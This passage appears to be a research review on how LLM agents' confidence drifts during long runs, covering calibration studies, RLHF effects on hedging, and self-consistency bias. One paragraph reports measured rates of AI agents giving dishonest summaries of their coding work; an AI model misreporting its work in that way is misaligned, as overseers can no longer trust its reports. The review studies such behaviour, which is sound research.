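Two surveys published in 2026 examine how an agent's uncertainty should change as it works. One, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues), gives the example of a flight-booking agent that starts out unsure of the traveller's dates and budget. The agent can remove that uncertainty by asking the traveller and querying the database, but not by further reasoning alone.

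The footbridge agent has a similar option. Suppose the town keeps a photograph collection from 1991. If the bridge opened in 1987, there is an 80% chance that it appears in the collection, and if it opened in 1997, it can't appear. The agent can then expect one of two results:

- It finds the bridge, with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, and its confidence in 1987 should rise to 100%.
- It doesn't find the bridge, with probability 44%, and its confidence should fall to 0.14 / 0.44 ≈ 32%.

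The average is still 70%, as the martingale rule requires, but the agent can expect to end up less uncertain. The expected reduction is the mutual information between the claim $C$ and the observation $O$:

$$I(C;O) = H(C) - H(C \mid O),$$

where $H$ is entropy. For the photographs, entropy falls from 0.88 bits to an average of 0.40. For the undated drawings, $I(C;O)$ is zero if bridges of both dates would have had similar drawings, so reading them should not change the agent's confidence in the date at all.

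Many existing measures ignore this distinction. Oh and colleagues define the uncertainty of a whole run as the uncertainty of the initial request plus that of every action $A_i$ and observation $O_i$, given what came before:

$$U(\text{run}) = U(\text{request}) + \sum_i \bigl[U(A_i \mid \text{before}) + U(O_i \mid \text{before}, A_i)\bigr].$$

When uncertainty is measured by entropy, none of these terms can be negative, so their total never falls, even when the agent finds conclusive evidence. The total measures how unpredictable the run was rather than how much doubt remains about the answer. Oh and colleagues therefore argue that a model of agent uncertainty must also account for actions that gather information.

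Falling uncertainty does not necessarily mean a run is going well. In simulated customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 as agents, the average uncertainty of the agents' actions fell more sharply late in failed telecom runs than in successful ones. The agents' stated confidence, averaged over each run, predicted success with AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.69.

The second survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), discusses unreliable observations. A tool may return noisy, incomplete or outdated results, and checking a second source can help. When one agent accepts a confident claim from another, it inherits the uncertainty behind the claim, often without any information about the source of that uncertainty. If a second agent read "bridge opened 1987" in the notes and agreed, its agreement would add no evidence, because both agents would be relying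 on the same blurred scan. Agents with similar training may also make the same mistakes independently.

### Irrelevant text can raise confidence

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, tested how irrelevant text in a model's context affects its reasoning. When they put long passages from Shakespeare's plays before mathematics problems, models wrote shorter reasoning traces. On one set of olympiad problems, Qwen3.5-27B's average trace shrank from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. The largest reduction in trace length in any condition was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on science questions that followed an unrelated question in the same conversation.

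Most of the lost text was checking. In Qwen3-32B's traces on easier problems, the part before the first candidate answer shrank by 12.4% and the part after it by 36.1%. The researchers then removed the last 64 tokens of each trace and had the model rewrite them with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt, to rule out differences between the traces. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no added text and 46% of the time with about 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The share of continuations containing "wait" fell from 11% to 5%.

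They also asked Qwen3-32B how confident it was in the same shortened traces. The table gives the share that received the highest possible score.

| Where the trace came from | No added text | 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | Earlier unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Problem after Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
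| Problem after another question | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

The reasoning is identical within each row, so better work on the problem cannot explain the rise in confidence. Likewise, the undated drawings would not change the evidence in the footbridge run, but reading them might still make the agent more confident.

Rodionov and colleagues caution that their contexts are artificial. Tool output in a real run usually has some connection to the task. The share of top scores also does not show how much average confidence rose. But long runs collect a lot of text unrelated to any particular claim, so the effect is a plausible cause of confidence creep in agents.

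### Search results and code errors

Whether tools make agents overconfident may depend on the tool. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared search, which supplies evidence, with a code interpreter, which runs the agent's Python programs and reports any errors. They ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with no tool, with a prompt telling it to use the tool, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded successful tool use. They tested search on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, and code on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and on MATH-500.

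Their measure is average stated confidence on questions that the model got wrong in all three settings.

| Questions | Tool | Accuracy: none, prompted, trained | Confidence when wrong: none, prompted, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | search | 15.5%, 34.3%, 43.1% | 87.9%, 90.1%, 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | search | 18.7%, 22.4%, 27.4% | 85.9%, 91.1%, 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | code | 12.2%, 4.4%, 18.2% | 96.8%, 91.5%, 86.8% |
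| AIME 2025 | code | 15.7%, 5.8%, 19.8% | 96.8%, 90.4%, 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | code | 63.4%, 48.6%, 77.0% | 97.1%, 91.3%, 89.0% |

Between the first setting and the last, search raised confidence in wrong answers by 7 to 11 points, while code lowered it by 8 to 10. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from feedback. A faulty program often crashes, so the agent can see that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns something, and an agent may treat getting results, or merely having searched, as support for its answer.

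The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because every search question was factual and every code question was mathematical. The measure also leaves out confidence in right answers. On NQ, confidence in wrong answers rose by 7 points, but accuracy rose by 28, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy probably narrowed. On AIME 2024, prompting the model to use code lowered its confidence in wrong answers by 5 points but also lowered its accuracy by 8, which doesn't show better calibration.

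Another comparison in the paper suggests that the main problem is that the model's confidence does not respond to what its search finds. The same search-trained model answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, first with a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia and then with live web search. Its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 76.2%, and its ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.213. Since ECE is at least as large as mean confidence minus accuracy, mean confidence was at most about 96% with Wikipedia and 98% with the web. If the model was overconfident throughout the range, its mean confidence equaled these limits, so it was almost equally confident with both sources despite the large difference in accuracy.

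### Training for accuracy and calibration together

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to state a confidence $q$ with each answer, and rewarded both the answer and the confidence. Their starting point was an existing reward based on the Brier score:

$$R = y - \lambda(q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\lambda = 1$, a model that is right with probability $p$ and honestly reports $q=p$ earns an average reward of

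$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

On hard questions, this gives little incentive to find the answer, because improving from a 10% to a 20% chance of being correct adds only 0.03 to the reward. Qwen2.5-3B trained this way had an ECE of just 0.091 on NQ, but its accuracy was 22.3%, about half that of an agent trained only to search.

Their Margin-Separated Calibration Reward (MSCR) guarantees a larger difference between right and wrong answers:

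$$R_{\text{MSCR}} =
\begin{cases}
1 + \beta_1\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] & \text{if right,}\\
-\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if wrong.}
\end{cases}$$

Every right answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. With both coefficients set to 1, a right answer at 90% confidence earns 1.99 and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. The confidence that maximises the expected reward is

$$q^* = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2(1-p)},$$

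which equals $p$ only if the coefficients are equal. In that case, MSCR is the Brier-based reward with extra weight on being right. If $\beta_1$ were twice $\beta_2$, a model with a 50% chance of being right would do best to report 67%.

The table gives the ECE of agents trained only to search and of agents trained with MSCR. All of them searched the fixed copy of Wikipedia, and the training data included NQ and HotpotQA but not SimpleQA Verified.

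| Model | NQ | HotpotQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.528 → 0.303 | 0.699 → 0.286 | 0.610 → 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.363 → 0.238 | 0.424 → 0.326 | 0.441 → 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.452 → 0.272 | 0.408 → 0.269 | 0.287 → 0.106 |

Accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +8.2 points, so the better calibration did not come from giving up on hard questions. The agents' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably. On SimpleQA Verified, for example, the 3B model's AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.763. The calibration improvement carried over to live web search.

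A version trained to use code also improved, with ECE falling from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024 and from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500. An ECE of 0.573 is still very high, so using a code interpreter did not make this model's confidence reliable on hard problems. All of the models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters and gave short answers that were clearly right or wrong, so it is unclear whether the method works for large agents writing long reports.

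### Doubt halfway through a run

The experiments with search and code measured confidence at the end of a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence at every step. Five open-weight models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters answered difficult research questions in English and Chinese, using up to 80 searches and page visits. The researchers checked how well confidence at each point predicted whether the final answer was right.

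Halfway through the run, stated confidence and four measures based on token probabilities all had average AUROCs of 0.60 or less. All were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. Stated confidence reached 0.85 at the last step, so it became a good predictor only once the agent had finished.

Li and colleagues attribute the delay to agents changing direction. In 86.8% of runs on BrowseComp, a set of questions about obscure facts, the agent abandoned a line of search at least once, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. In one example, an agent looks for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence starts at 70%, a judgement about a search it later drops, and falls to 55% over four searches that use only some of the clues or combine them in new ways. It then opens a page on Francis L. Bartels, who fits the description, and its confidence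 climbs to 95% as it checks the details. This rise is justified because the page bears on the question.

Compared with the average over the first 70% of a run, final confidence was 15 points higher in runs that ended with a right answer and 6 points lower in the others. The agents were right in 32% to 50% of runs, depending on the question set. At those rates, the two changes nearly cancel out:

$$0.32 \times 15 - 0.68 \times 6 \approx 0.7 \qquad 0.50 \times 15 - 0.50 \times 6 = 4.5.$$

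Mean confidence rose by only about 1 to 5 points, and most of the movement was in the right direction. This is some of the best evidence that observations can correct an agent's confidence, though the agents may have been overconfident throughout.

Coding agents did much worse in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026). For 100 software tasks, a second copy of the agent's model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished patch (the proposed code change). The initial estimates for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude are calculated from the reported gaps.

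| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 69% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell as the second copy read more of the work, which brought the averages for GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini closer to their actual success rates. But it fell about equally in runs that would succeed and runs that would fail. At the 75% mark, the AUROCs were 0.53 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.52 for Claude. A general loss of confidence can shrink the overconfidence gap even if the model has learned nothing about the task at hand.

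Showing the model the finished patch then raised all three estimates sharply, most of all Claude's, from 17% to 61%. Kaddour and colleagues think the estimates rise because the patch looks plausible. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it lacked the exact name of a browser setting. The later review contained the judgment that the patch's logic "seems sound" and an estimate of 82%, but the patch failed.

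The jump may also reflect a handoff, since the reviewer received the patch without the record of how the agent had produced it, including any false starts or doubts. The prompts differed as well, so the study can't show how much of the jump came from the missing record. The reviewer could read the code but not run it, whereas Li and colleagues' agents could check a candidate answer against further pages. This may be why confidence at the end was informative in Li and colleagues' study but nearly useless in the other.

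### Calibration for the run as a whole

Since no single step contains all the evidence, a confidence estimate could draw on the whole run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, define a calibrated estimate as a function $F$ of the complete trajectory $\mathcal{T}$, the record of actions, observations and token probabilities, such that

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid F(\mathcal{T}) = c] \approx c \quad \text{for every } c,$$

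where $y$ is 1 if the run succeeds. This is ordinary calibration, applied to whole runs instead of single answers.

Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC) computes 48 features from the token probabilities and the structure of the run. The features describe how confidence changes between steps, how stable it is within a step, what it was at the first and last steps, and how long the run was. A logistic regression, trained on runs with known outcomes, weights the features. The researchers used eight datasets: SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA for factual questions; MATH-500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) for harder reasoning; and GAIA for tasks that require planning and tools.

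| Method | SimpleQA: ECE, AUROC | GPQA: ECE, AUROC | HLE: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.656, 0.614 |
| Token probability at last step | 0.101, 0.699 | 0.424, 0.614 | 0.686, 0.604 |
| Last step, rescaled | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.436, 0.628 |
| HTC with automatically selected features | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

HTC could have achieved most of the drop in ECE on HLE, from 0.686 to 0.031, just by learning from its labelled runs how often the agent fails on that dataset. Giving every run the average success rate would already produce an ECE near zero, but it would not improve AUROC. HTC's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.09 higher than that of the last step's token probability, so the rest of the run contains some extra information, but not much.

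HTC also depends on being trained on similar tasks. A version trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than one trained on HotpotQA itself, but its ECE on GPQA was 0.304. A version trained on MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.504 on HLE. A version trained on seven other datasets was better calibrated on GAIA than one trained on GAIA itself (an ECE of 0.118 against 0.142), though its AUROC was lower (0.647 against 0.686).

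Zhang and colleagues estimate confidence after a run has ended. To study creep, an estimate must also be calibrated during it. Lin and colleagues require this separately at every checkpoint $t$:

$$P(y = 1 \mid \hat{R}_t = r) = r \quad \text{for every } r \text{ and every } t,$$

where $\hat{R}_t$ is the estimated chance of success at that point. Suppose an agent always reports 60%, but 80% of its runs succeed among those measured at step 5 and 40% among those measured at step 40. With equal numbers at each point, the pooled success rate is 60% and the agent appears perfectly calibrated. In experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that pooling did hide overconfidence that appeared only late. The agents' stated confidence also failed to beat consistently a baseline that used only the step number. However, only long runs reach the later checkpoints, so a late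 gap can reflect harder tasks as well as rising confidence.

They also prove that an agent can be well calibrated at each step and still be poorly calibrated for the whole run. The footbridge agent might correctly give 70% to the date and 70% to the exemption. Both claims depend on the same blurred digit, so the chance that both are right is also 70%, but multiplying the two gives 49%. If two steps could succeed only in opposite circumstances, they could never both succeed, so the product would be too high.

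### Honesty in agents' final reports

Developers also test how agents describe their finished work. In a review of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Digital Applied (2026) reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. This rate measures honesty rather than calibration, because an agent can honestly repeat a note that no longer records the original uncertainty. The footbridge report would pass a test that compared it with the agent's notes but fail one that compared it with the scan.

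## Whether training or the model's own earlier text is the cause

Confidence could rise within an output because training on human text and human judgements of answers has taught the model to sound sure. It could also rise because each sentence the model adds makes it more confident in what it has already claimed, as in the Hypothesis Lock-In model and in snowballing.

If training on people's preferences caused the model to drop its "may" in the footbridge answer, a version from before that training should drop it less often. If the model's own earlier text is the cause, both versions should state the 1987 date with more confidence as they write more that relies on it, but not if they write about something else. The two causes can also work together, since training determines how a model responds to its own text.

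### Hedges before and after RLHF

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better answer from each pair. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked three GPT-3 models from successive training stages to answer multiple-choice questions and express their certainty. The base and fine-tuned models used more hedges than boosters, and the RLHF model did the opposite. The same reversal occurred between the base and final versions of LLaMA-2. Across nine publicly deployed models, answers with hedges were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers with boosters, so the hedges were informative.

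To find the source of the reversal, the researchers gave an open reward model short replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies with boosters 0.82 and replies with hedges −1.86. Reward models usually learn scores $R$ such that

$$P(\text{people prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

By this formula, a lead of 5.89 points means a 99.7% chance that people prefer the plain statement to the hedged one. People's choices in the reward model's training data show a much weaker preference. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so people leaned towards plain statements rather than emphatic ones. The reward model seems to have exaggerated that preference, though the test replies contained little besides the hedge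 or booster, which would magnify the effect of either on the score.

A preference for plain statements is enough to raise expressed confidence. In another experiment in the same paper, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with boosters.

### Stated confidence before and after RLHF

Reward models also give higher ratings to answers with high confidence scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to the end of answers from a preference dataset. The reward models rated the high-confidence version above the low-confidence one even when people had rejected the answer.

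Leng and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, among other work, for the finding that RLHF tends to make models overconfident, possibly by concentrating probability on fewer answers. In their own experiments on stated confidence, they trained a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B further with RLHF in two ways. Both used the same reward model, but one used ordinary prompts and the other added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts.

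The table gives results for direct answers without reasoning. Implied confidence is accuracy plus ECE, the highest mean confidence that those figures allow.

| Questions | ECE: before, after RLHF, after RLHF with scores | Implied confidence: before, after RLHF, after RLHF with scores |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.093, 0.068, 0.096 | 96.6%, 97.9%, 100.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208, 0.173, 0.222 | 92.6%, 93.7%, 99.7% |
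| TruthfulQA | 0.461, 0.425, 0.548 | 87.3%, 89.0%, 98.8% |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431, 0.408, 0.495 | 91.1%, 91.2%, 99.6% |
| Object counting | 0.505, 0.508, 0.497 | 98.8%, 99.9%, 100.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.861, 0.884, 0.895 | 98.3%, 99.4%, 100.0% |

Ordinary RLHF raised implied confidence by less than two points on every set. On four of them, accuracy rose by more than that, so expected calibration error (ECE) fell. This contradicts the paper's summary, which describes a general loss of calibration. When Llama reasoned step by step, ECE fell on five of the six sets. When Mistral-7B answered directly, ECE was higher on five sets, but never by more than 0.017.

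The version whose training included confidence scores was far worse. It gave nearly full confidence to everything, and its scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.52). This is good evidence that a biased reward model can teach a language model to overstate its confidence. It also suggests that the bias affects stated confidence much less when the training prompts don't ask for a confidence score.

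### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers also train and compare models on tests with known answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most of these tests reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, it scores $p$ points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing gives a higher average score even when $p$ is tiny.

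Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and their best guesses on the other 40 are right 10% of the time:

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 |

The guessing model scores four points higher despite giving 36 false answers. A developer who picks the model with the higher score, or trains directly on the score, will favour guessing. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked for Kalai's birthday in three separate requests, each with the instruction to answer only if it knew.

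The argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it explains less about how they word their answers. A grader that checks only the date gives "probably 1987" and "1987" the same mark. Hedging lowers the score only if the grader treats a hedged answer as no answer.

If grading counts only the final answer of a reasoning trace, the model can express doubt along the way without losing points, but ending with "I don't know" gives up the chance of a point. Training would then favour traces that begin doubtfully and end in an answer, like the one in which gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to answering 2005. The model would not have to become more confident to do this, since under this kind of grading even a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth submitting.

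Kalai and colleagues also question how far false statements can be blamed on a model's own earlier words, such as the opening "Adam Kalai was born on", which commits the model to giving a date. Their mathematical argument that base models will make errors applies to any system fitted to the distribution of human text, whether or not it writes one word at a time. The argument concerns how often models make false statements, not whether their confidence grows afterwards.

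### Why a confident style does not explain a rise

A general preference for confident text should make a model sound surer throughout an answer, but it doesn't explain why the end would be firmer than the beginning. If RLHF added 10 points of expressed confidence to every sentence, an answer that would have risen from 50% to 60% would rise from 60% to 70%, which is the same increase.

A constant preference for confident sentences can look like rising confidence if researchers select answers that open with a hedge. Suppose a model hedges 10% of its sentences, regardless of where they come in the answer. Across all its answers, the rate stays at 10%, but among answers that open with a hedge, it falls from 100% in the first sentence to 10% in the second. To check for this effect, researchers can instead select answers that end with a hedge. If position doesn't matter, only 10% of those answers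 should also open with one.

Training could produce a genuine rise in confidence only if the training text or the rewards favoured doubt near the beginning of an answer or firmness near the end. The reward-model experiments don't show such a difference. Zhou and colleagues tested replies that resembled the opening words of an answer, and the reward model penalised hedges in them. Leng and colleagues put confidence scores at the end of answers, and the reward models penalised doubt there too. Zhou and colleagues also counted hedges in chosen and rejected texts, but they didn't count beginnings and endings separately. A direct test would move the same hedge from the first sentence of an answer to the last and compare the reward model's scores.

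People may tend to open with a hedge in some settings. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted expressions of certainty in posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared about twice as often in answers as in questions, while "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared less than half as often. People answering often wrote "I think" to be polite, as in "I think this should work for you", followed by instructions. A model trained on such posts could open with a hedge and then continue without hedges, even if its confidence had not increased.

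But these counts compare questions with answers, not the start of an answer with its end. Thelwall's study of journal articles did compare different parts of a text, but a model imitating the pattern he found in many fields would write firm openings as well as firm endings.

### What happens when a model sees its own answer

Text that a model has already written can raise its confidence without any new information. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again. The second prompt showed the model's first answer in half of the conditions and "xx" in its place in the other half. Because a language model has no memory of its first answer beyond the text in the prompt, replacing the answer in effect erased that memory, which is impossible with people.

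The second prompt also included advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The researchers measured confidence from the answer probabilities, after rescaling them to match accuracy, and compared it with the confidence an ideal reasoner would have given the first reading and the advice. The table shows how far Gemma 3 12B's confidence in its first answer differed from that ideal.

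| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 points | +21.0 points |
| Agrees | +5.1 points | +9.0 points |
| Disagrees | −30.0 points | +8.6 points |

The top row isolates the effect of the model seeing its own answer, because it got no new information in either case. Its average confidence was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden but 21 points too high when the answer was shown, and in the latter case it never changed its answer. Across all types of advice, it changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar effect in people, and also found it in GPT-4o and o1-preview.

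Three further experiments tested possible causes. The first tested whether the model was merely copying. The researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and showed it a wrong first answer. It changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so its response still depended on the question. The second tested whether text in the prompt was overriding knowledge from training. The researchers invented cities and put their latitudes in the prompt, and the bias was about the same size. In the third, they attributed the first answer to a different model, and the bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden.

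The last result counts against any explanation in which an answer gains support just by being in the context, because the effect depended on the model treating the answer as its own. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model treats its earlier choice as a sign of the evidence that led to it. Its confidence already reflects that evidence, so the model counts it twice. All of the earlier text in a single long answer is the model's own, so the bias could operate there too. In an agent run, the bias might weaken at a handoff if the receiving agent's context shows that another agent wrote the notes.

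Unlike a hedged prose answer, the first answer in the experiment was a single letter with no hedge, and the model wrote nothing to develop it between the two readings. If an earlier answer indicates how strong the evidence behind it was, "may have opened in 1987" should indicate weaker evidence than "opened in 1987" and raise confidence less, but the experiment did not test this.

When the advice disagreed with Gemma's first answer and that answer was hidden, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as an ideal reasoner would have. Kumaran and colleagues think RLHF may cause this oversensitivity by encouraging models to defer to others, and they suggest testing models trained without it. The same test would show whether RLHF also contributes to the choice-supportive bias.

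### Changing the phrases in a reasoning trace

If earlier text raises confidence, changing that text should change confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* tested this on seven models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers used regression to find phrases of up to five words that were associated with a higher probability for the chosen answer. They then told each model to avoid the top five phrases and had it answer the questions again. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell for six of the seven models and stayed the same for the seventh.

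The researchers expected more overconfidence when they told the models to use the same phrases, and they reported finding it. But their table shows that ECE fell in five of the seven models. The most extreme case was Phi-4 mini, whose accuracy dropped from 66.0% to 24.5% and whose ECE dropped from 0.285 to 0.132. By the inequality used above, its mean confidence after the change was at most 37.7%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level before the change, its mean confidence was then 94.5%. So phrases chosen to raise the model's confidence seem to have lowered it drastically.

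Telling a model to use or avoid certain phrases evidently changes more than those phrases, and may disrupt its reasoning. A third experiment avoided this problem by making the phrases less probable as the model wrote, without mentioning them in the prompt. This reduced ECE in several models and generally left accuracy intact. The phrases probably have some influence, but the study doesn't show that adding them makes a model more confident.

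The paper also reports that the length of the reasoning did not affect confidence. This counts against the simplest version of the second explanation, in which confidence grows with the amount of text. The text's content seems to matter more, as in the masking experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning*. Irrelevant passages from Shakespeare did raise one model's stated confidence, but they came before the problem, not in the reasoning.

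### Whether internal doubt changes or only the wording

A model that stops writing "may" could have become more confident, or it could be just as uncertain but no longer express it. The difference affects the model's behavior as well as its wording. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option factual questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o's answer probabilities, measured earlier without that option, predicted its abstentions much better than question difficulty did. It was as likely to abstain as to answer when its rescaled confidence was about 77%.

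The researchers then altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They found the difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted that difference as the model worked. Abstentions fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The accuracy of the answers it did give fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Out of 100 questions, these rates give:

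| Push | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 19.8 | 13.7 | 66.5 |
| Towards high confidence | 49.9 | 43.1 | 7.0 |

Wrong answers tripled when the researchers pushed the model's internal confidence up, although the push gave it no information. If writing a long answer raises confidence in the same way, the model will also become less willing to withdraw a doubtful claim. However, the researchers defined high confidence as a wide margin between the best answer and abstaining, so their push may have acted partly on the model's willingness to answer.

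Internal confidence also seems to have more than one component. In all four models, stated confidence predicted abstention independently of answer probability, though it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. Tests on internal activations suggested that each measure captures only part of what the model represents. One component could therefore rise during an output while another stays level. That would fit *The Cost of Reasoning*, in which answer probabilities rose with reasoning but self-reports did not.

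Braun and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's activations still contain information about which answers are doubtful when its reasoning ends. They measured the model's internal doubt at the marker that closes the reasoning, just before the answer. Among traces of similar length, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.68 in three models, compared with 0.52 to 0.53 for length alone. Combining the measure with the average uncertainty of the model's token probabilities raised the AUROCs to between 0.68 and 0.71.

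These readings don't show whether doubt had fallen since the start, because the evaluation used only the reading at the end. Braun and colleagues do follow individual answers word by word. In one, Qwen3.5 writes that Hamlet "did genuinely love Ophelia", and the readings indicate conflicting evidence as the sentence turns to his cruelty. But the method shows each type of doubt only as a share of the total, so it can't show whether the total rose or fell.

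Confidence creep probably reflects a change in the model's answer probabilities in some cases and only a change in wording in others. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with cities, the answer probabilities rose. When Belem and colleagues had models rewrite scientific claims, changes in the wording had almost no relation to the models' own assessments of the claims.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

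To separate the two explanations, researchers could give a base model and the same model after fine-tuning and RLHF identical hedged and unhedged openings to continue. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023, placing 50 openings, such as "I'm certain it's" and "I would need to double check but maybe it's", after trivia questions and letting models complete them.

| Model | Right after boosters | Right after hedges | Difference |
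|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 39.2% | 46.8% | 7.6 points |
| text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | 58.9% | 64.2% | 5.3 points |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 82.2% | 2.9 points |

All three models were more accurate after hedges than after confident openings like "We realize it's", mainly because the confident openings lowered accuracy. The base model was at least as sensitive to the wording as the post-trained one, so RLHF did not create this sensitivity. After a hedge, the base model also spread its probability slightly more evenly over the alternatives to its top choice. But the models wrote only ten tokens, too few to show whether confidence rises as an answer develops.

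A fuller experiment would run the clean test described earlier on both versions, with continuations of several paragraphs and control passages on an unrelated subject. The possible causes predict different results after a hedged opening:

| Cause | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF favours plain statements everywhere | keeps hedging at its usual rate | drops hedges soon after the opening, with no rise in answer probability |
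| Human text puts hedges first | drops hedges as the answer goes on | does the same, unless later training changes the habit |
| Training rewards a definite final answer | no special change at the end | commits to an answer near the end |
| The model's own text raises its confidence | answer probability rises if the text develops the claim | answer probability also rises |

Suppose accuracy stays at 50% throughout. The base version's mean confidence in the opening claims goes from 50% to 60%, and the post-trained version's from 60% to 85%. Post-training has then added 10 points at the start and another 15 to the rise:

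$$(85 - 60) - (60 - 50) = 15.$$

The base version's own 10-point rise needs a different explanation. If it disappears in the control passages, developing the claim must have caused it.

Researchers could also offer the post-trained version a chance to withdraw its claim at the end. If its wording has become firmer but it withdraws just as readily, the change may be only in the wording. In half of the runs, they could tell it that another model wrote the opening. If confidence rises less in those runs, the cause is probably the same bias that Kumaran and colleagues found.

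Such a test is harder with base models because they do not follow instructions reliably. Researchers would have to present each question and opening as ordinary text and use answer probabilities instead of asking for a confidence score. Leng and colleagues' comparison of a fine-tuned model with its RLHF version avoids this difficulty because both can follow instructions, but it can isolate only the effect of the last training stage.

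The base and post-trained versions of a model will also write different continuations. The post-trained version's confidence might rise more because its text contains more invented supporting details, or because the same details affect its confidence more strongly. To find out which, researchers could run each version on the other's text and measure its confidence at the same points. If the base version's confidence rises just as much on the post-trained version's text, the extra confidence comes from what that text contains. If it does not, training has changed how the model responds to the same words.

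## What reduces unwarranted confidence late in an output

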